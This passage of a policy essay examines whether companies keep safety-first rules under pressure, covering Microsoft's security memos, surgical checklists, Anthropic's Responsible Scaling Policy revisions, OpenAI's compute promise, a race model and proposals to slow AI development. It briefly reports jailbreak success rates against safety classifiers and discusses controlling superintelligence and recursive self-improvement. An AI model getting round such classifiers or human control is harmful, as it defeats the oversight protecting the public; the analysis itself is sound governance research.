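Outsiders were less impressed. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to measure than performance or a list of features. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reported that the security expert Russ Cooper wanted Microsoft to do more. When Server 2003 launched that April, a commentary in Redmond Channel Partner (2003) noted that Microsoft had issued two new critical bulletins for its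 existing products the night before. It predicted that the new generation of server systems would take several years to reach even half of the machines in use.

That August the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, which Microsoft's long review had missed.

Over the next few years, Microsoft built the ranking into its development process. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps the company added. Designers had to model possible threats, programmers had to scan their code with automated tools, and testers had to look for security flaws. A central security team reviewed the product before release. This process was much closer to a launch gate than Gates's memo was, and it didn't depend on each engineer remembering the memo.

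#### The second memo

Microsoft ranked security first again in 2024, after serious breaches. Hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of senior American officials in 2023. Republic World's *Tradeoff between security and another priority?* (2024) reported that the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The board also concluded that the company had drifted from the principle in Gates's memo.

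As chief executive, Nadella told staff in his memo *Prioritizing security above all else* that if security conflicted with another priority, their answer should be "Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems. He had already told investors that security came "before all other features and investments", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

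Unlike Gates, Nadella backed the instruction by tying part of senior leaders' pay to progress towards security milestones. Microsoft also made security a "Core Priority" in every employee's performance review, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*.

Nadella's pay for that year shows how small the penalty could be. According to Microsoft's October 2024 proxy statement, he asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures. The reduction, from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million, was roughly 6% of the total pay he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million.

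Seventeen days after the memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved images of a user's screen so the user could search them later. Security researchers found that malicious software could easily read what Recall had stored. In June, days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed it, and didn't release Recall generally until April 2025. The memo hadn't stopped the company from announcing an insecure feature. It may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the researchers' criticism seems to have been the immediate cause.

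Outside evidence since the memo is mixed. BeyondTrust, a security company, counted a record 1,360 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products in 2024, although slightly fewer were critical than the year before. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through Microsoft's SharePoint software after the company's first fix proved incomplete. Neither fact shows how often Microsoft's staff now choose security over a deadline, and a breach can exploit code written years before the memo.

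### What a compulsory stop can do

Surgery provides much better data on whether compulsory gates, which force people to stop and check, improve results. These data don't show how people rank goals, because nobody in an operating theatre argues that speed matters more than the patient's survival.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team pauses to go through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had made hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists. It compared the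 three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario neither change was statistically significant, so chance could explain both of them.

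The Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything like the earlier result. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Checklists may still help, because if the small fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

Ontario's hospitals already had much lower death rates, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part and received help introducing the checklist. That study also had no comparison group, so other improvements made at the same time could have saved some of the patients.

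Another explanation is that many Ontario teams weren't really using the checklist, even though nearly all the hospitals reported almost perfect use. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial alongside the study that this was probably true. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals supports the idea that a checklist can work when teams take it seriously. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical departments introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

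Launch gates at AI companies could fail the way Ontario's checklists may have. Staff can run every required test and complete every form without looking very hard for a reason to stop. After its sycophancy problem, OpenAI decided to let testers' concerns block a launch. That policy is harder to reduce to a form, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever approves the release.

### Anthropic's threshold for Claude Opus 4

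The best early example of an AI company following a threshold rule is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic activated the safeguards although it hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. It had ruled that out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. In one of its tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. That was worrying, but it didn't prove that the model could help somebody succeed in practice.

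Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day and under the same policy, but kept it at the lower safety level. The difference in safeguards therefore followed from the company's assessment of each model, not from a general change that coincided with the launch.

The stricter level had two parts. The first was more than 100 security measures that made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. The second was a set of safeguards against people trying to get help with weapons, mainly classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones.

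Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers on another model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and made it refuse ordinary requests slightly more often. These are the company's own figures and don't measure the exact system that protected Opus 4, but they suggest that the rule made Opus 4 harder to jailbreak and more expensive to run.

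It's much less clear that the rule delayed the release. Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards and launched the model with them in place, so it gave up less than a company would if it had to hold back a finished product until it could comply. Anthropic had also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet the week before the launch, by narrowing the kinds of insider it covered. The decision is therefore good evidence that a threshold can change the conditions of a release, but only weak evidence that it can stop one.

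Even so, the rule let executives act without first agreeing on whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI handled Astra in much the same way in August 2026, which delayed some of the company's work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI tried a fixed budget share. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the next four years.

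Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike had already written publicly, as he resigned, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement is stronger evidence because he put his name to it, but it confirms only that there was a shortage, not how large it was. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months after making the promise.

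People outside OpenAI couldn't tell how much computing capacity it owed the team, which was part of the trouble. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled its capacity every year. The promise could mean that the team would get 20 units in each of the four years, or that it would get 5 units a year, for a total of 20.

| Year | Total capacity | Team's share if it keeps 20 units | Team's share if it gets 5 units a year |
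|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

If OpenAI gave the team 5% of the company's computing power in the first year, it would be far short of its promise on one reading and exactly on schedule on the other. It could even have given the team very little at first and claimed it would provide the rest later, though it's hard to see how it could have done so once the team no longer existed.

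Fortune's report suggests that OpenAI's promise had little influence on who got the chips, since a team with a clear entitlement wouldn't have needed to keep asking for them. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024.

### What the effective procedures had in common

Four conditions might explain why some of these procedures changed decisions more than others. A rule should be easier to follow if people can tell when it applies and who decides. It should be harder to ignore if ignoring it has consequences for somebody and outsiders can see what happened.

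| Procedure | Measurable trigger | Named decider | Cost of ignoring it | Outside visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 memo and halt | None in the memo, but the halt covered specific teams | Gates and senior managers | None announced | The halt and later bulletins | About two months' work stopped |
| Microsoft, 2024 memo | None | Every employee | Lower pay or a worse review | Breaches and delays, but few internal choices | Mixed |
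| Ontario's checklists | Every operation | The surgical team | Embarrassing public figures | Reported use, but not how carefully teams used it | No significant change in deaths |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Whether tests could rule out a dangerous capability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Mainly damage to its reputation | A published explanation and system card | Stronger safeguards on one model |
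| OpenAI's 20% | A percentage, with no clear baseline or timetable | Nobody named in the promise | None stated | Very little until staff left | Reportedly not delivered |

The contrast between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's budget share fits the conditions well. Anthropic's executives had to reach and publish a conclusion about a particular model before releasing it. OpenAI's leaders could keep refusing requests for chips without ever publicly deciding to break the promise.

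Ontario fits less well, because its checklists had a clear trigger, an obvious group of people in charge and public reporting. The reports covered how often teams said they had used the checklist, which is easy to record but is a poor measure of how carefully they checked. An AI company that reports only how many safety tests it completed could have the same problem.

Microsoft's halt suggests that the authority and commitment of the people giving the order also matter. The halt had no announced penalty or numerical trigger, but the people who ordered it had the power to stop thousands of engineers and were willing to pay for it. They could also have cancelled it the next day. A procedure that depends on the person at the top can therefore change a lot without binding that person.

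These comparisons can't separate the effects of the four conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and there are only five cases, all well known partly because they went unusually well or badly. Complying was also easier for Anthropic, which had its safeguards ready, than for OpenAI, which would have had to take scarce chips from other projects.

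An AI company could produce better evidence by using the Norwegian hospitals' method. It could introduce a new launch gate in its product teams one at a time, in random order, and compare how many faults reached users before and after. Severe accidents would be too rare to reveal a difference, but smaller faults, such as an update that the company has to withdraw, might be common enough. The company would also need to record which launches the gate delayed and for how long.

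## Do priority rules survive when following them is costly?

Anthropic followed its threshold rule in May 2025, after months of preparing the safeguards the rule required. Nine months later, it dropped a part of the same policy that might have stopped its work for years.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework from an AI company. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that the company called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

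The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved it for an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and more AI would help to prevent it. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to act.

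Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did, but it turned several stronger ones, such as protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers, into "industry-wide recommendations". The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, and the next one is now a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

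Williams and Freund point out that the default changed as well. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it now stays with the weaker safeguards when it would previously have kept the strong ones. That must happen quite often, since AI companies keep their unreleased models secret.

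Version 3.4, of July 2026, still obliges Anthropic to delay if it is clearly ahead in automating AI research, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument. The second condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one competitor cannot make such an argument. If each of three competitors had an independent 80% chance of making one, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

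### Why Anthropic changed the rule

When version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came out in February 2026, Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a longer and rather different defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), where he wrote that he was mainly correcting design flaws. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

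Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its demands were achievable. Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak because the policy gave many busy teams a common goal. The results for security were mixed. He worries that the company put so much effort into preventing model theft that it neglected duller work that would have made it safer in general.

Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of needing the next level of safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in that time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting it just as severely. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope they were enough. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would burden the company so heavily.

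Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Nine months after giving Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused in this zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out a pause to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want to be committed to one.

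Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which one company can't safely slow down unless the others do. Karnofsky disagrees, at least in part, writing, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem." The difference matters because the obvious remedy for a coordination problem is a rule that applies to every company. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had done less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning implied it should.

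Their overall view, which is their own and not GovAI's, went from negative to fairly positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the extra transparency, and noted that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

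### Was it ever a priority rule?

If a company can rewrite a priority rule just before it would constrain a decision, critics can fairly object that the company was always going to decide case by case.

Karnofsky's account gives this objection some support. Anthropic changed the policy when its leaders expected to reach the next level soon and saw no way to comply without sacrificing too much, though it didn't do so in the middle of a launch. In May 2025, a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, it had also made its security standard easier to meet.

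The policy made Anthropic build safeguards that it probably wouldn't have built otherwise, and run them at some expense, so the objection goes too far if it means that the rule did nothing. The company kept the rule when following it took months of work, but dropped it when that might have taken years. A company that weighed safety against capability, and gave safety a high weight, would have done the same. So the old policy is best understood as a priority rule with a limit on how much Anthropic would sacrifice to follow it, which the company hadn't stated and may not have known.

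Anthropic still paused after losing the rule, delaying pretraining in November, but its executives decided when to pause and for how long.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its own exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

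| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival that has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No exception needed for most of the stronger safeguards, unless rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

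OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's was in 2024, because a release is a public event, while being "about to" pass a threshold is a prediction. The public announcement should also make the clause embarrassing to use. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

The clause could still weaken safeguards across the industry. A single careless release by a third company would give OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements, and other companies with similar clauses could then cite OpenAI.

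In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Constantin reported that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still applied the old framework to Astra and placed the model at the Critical level. This counts in the company's favour, since it could have used the rewrite as a reason to omit the level.

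OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by the end of November. *Safety*, a list of the company's posts, has no new framework among the entries from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new procedures but doesn't announce a new framework. Models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains frontier models without live internet access.

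These changes make the rules stricter. However, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear when a review is required. Until the new framework is published, nobody outside the company can tell whether the exception for rivals' releases will survive, or on what terms.

### When does one company's caution slow the others?

Both companies assume that if they alone are cautious, somebody worse could take the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this kind of race, in which teams give up safety for speed and the first to finish wins. In the model, the race became more dangerous when there were more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams knew more about each other's capabilities.

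A simpler race between two equally capable companies shows when one company's promise can change what the other does. Each company chooses to be fast or careful, and winning is worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins with probability $w$. A careful winner never causes an accident, but a fast winner might, so a win by a fast company gives both companies an expected accident loss of $A$ each.

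Suppose the rival is careful. Being careful too is worth 50, while being fast is worth $100w - wA$. Careful is therefore the better choice when

$$A > \frac{100w - 50}{w}$$

If the rival is fast, being careful is worth $100(1-w) - wA$ and being fast is worth $50 - A$. Careful is now better only when

$$A > \frac{100w - 50}{1 - w}$$

With $w$ at 80%, the two limits are 37.5 and 150. The table gives the payoffs for two values of $A$ below 150.

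| Choices | Expected accident cost of 20 | Expected accident cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both fast | 30 each | −10 each |
| One fast, one careful | 64 for the fast one, 4 for the careful one | 32 for the fast one, −28 for the careful one |

When the accident penalty is 20, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. If one company commits to caution, its rival still races and gets 64, while the cautious company gets 4.

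At 60, a credible commitment by one company to be careful leads the other to be careful too. A company facing a careful rival gets 50 by being careful and only 32 by racing. Without the commitment, both could end up racing even though neither wants to, because a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Above 150, both are careful even without a commitment.

The limits also depend on how often a fast company beats a careful one. If it wins only 60% of the time, they fall to about 17 and 25, so caution is much easier to sustain. If it wins 90% of the time, they rise to about 44 and 400.

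A conditional promise can succeed where an unconditional one fails. Suppose the loss from accidents is 20 and one company credibly promises to copy whatever the other does. The rival can no longer get 64 by racing, because the first company would race too. It gets 50 if both go slowly and 30 if both race, so it slows down. This is a decent argument for Anthropic's decision to tie its safeguards to its competitors', but the promise works only if the companies can see each other's precautions and respond in time. Anthropic's conditions don't reliably meet that requirement, because it could often be unable to tell what a competitor has built.

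These results assume that the winner takes everything, caution removes all the risk, the companies choose only once, and both agree on the cost of an accident. If one executive thinks the cost is 60 and the other thinks it is 20, the first will be careful if the rival is, but the second will exploit a careful rival. The model also counts harm to strangers only where a company expects to pay for it, so racing could be far worse for the public than the payoffs indicate.

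Dario Amodei disputes another of the assumptions, that a company gains nothing by being careful. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice attracts talented staff and other companies copy it to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In the example, a company would stay careful alongside a careful rival if the reward for caution were worth more than 14, even with accidents at 20. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company racing to lead on safety is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and makes others do both.

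### Would shared limits settle it?

In the example, both companies do better when both are careful, so each should welcome a rule that also binds its rival. By September 2026, the leaders of both companies were asking for something like this. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough and companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so safety could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, joint work by industry and democratic governments to control the pace, and talks between the United States and China. OpenAI called for international standards that month, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

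#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

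An auditor could help with one problem in the example by letting companies check each other's precautions. That might be enough if they already fear an accident more than losing, but not if a company still gains by racing, because the accord sets no legal penalty for it. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

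#### Anthropic's proposal

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training models or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build more capable ones. Companies also couldn't train or deploy increasingly capable models without matching safety standards, Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

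This would give outsiders the power to say no, which neither the accord nor Anthropic's own policy does. InfoCom reports that federal law would set a minimum, states could go further, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm.

The waiting period is the easiest part to quantify. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that then build even better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported METR findings that AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If each generation needs help from the last one, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

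Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days per generation, which would allow 26 generations a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If runaway self-improvement took six generations, as he supposes it might, Anthropic's wait would add 84 days and the proposed law roughly 12 to 18 months. The real delays would be shorter, because older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait.

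The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 also roughly shows how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept on its own for the sake of caution. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

#### OpenAI's proposal

Within hours of Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far AI should surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this gives human control lexical priority. But the proposal doesn't set a level at which a company must stop or specify who would enforce it, as Infocom noted.

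OpenAI wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models cross an agreed capability threshold. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one.

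Pachocki, who had suggested shared measures of progress on 22 November, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they split text into tokens differently. If two models give the same passage the same overall probability, $10^{-100}$, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their perplexities are 10 and 5.9. Testing models on the same text and measuring per character would largely fix this. Pachocki also admits that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which is harder to fix. A company could use such reasoning to make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

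#### Whose interests do the proposals serve?

Critics see commercial advantage in these plans. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let incumbents shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. A law that covers only frontier models would burden a start-up that was about to catch up with the leading companies, but not most other start-ups.

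Amodei's proposals on China also have an obvious commercial benefit. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he backed three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they would also support his safety argument, since a larger lead would let American companies go more slowly. Both motives favor the same policy, so his support for it is little evidence of which one matters more.

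The wording of a bill is a better test. In October, safety advocates complained that a leaked bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company can sincerely want a shared rule but still want one it can easily follow.

Others think slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A ban would be easier to understand than a set of thresholds, but an American law wouldn't settle what other countries do.

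### Learning or giving way?

Companies should be able to change safety rules that don't work. Nobody in 2023 knew what models would be able to do in 2026, and Karnofsky is right that a rigid rule can misdirect effort. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that any change is dishonourable.

A company under pressure can usually find merits in relaxing a safeguard, so a better sign of learning is that its reason concerns the danger itself. If new tests show that a model can't do what the company feared, relaxing the safeguard is sensible even if it also saves money. If the company relaxes it because a rival has none, the model is just as dangerous as before. That may still be the right decision, but the company should describe it as a judgement about competition.

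By this standard, version 3.0 was a mixture. Anthropic had learnt that its security work was unbalanced and that its thresholds discouraged candour, but neither lesson required it to drop its commitment to pause. It could have rewritten the thresholds and kept the commitment. It dropped the commitment because it thought the disadvantages of acting alone were too great. OpenAI's changes since July look more like learning, because they followed a failure and made its rules stricter. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its largest run only after pausing it.

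The promises a company offers in exchange are also informative. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These promises would have demanded relatively little of the company, and it could have kept them whatever its rivals did.

A priority rule could also limit how soon it can be weakened. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. An AI company could similarly apply weaker safety rules only to models it hasn't begun to train, while applying stricter rules immediately. Executives would then have to decide whether to weaken a rule before they knew which finished model it would delay. The drawback is that the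 company would sometimes have to keep a bad rule for one more model, which could waste its security team's time.
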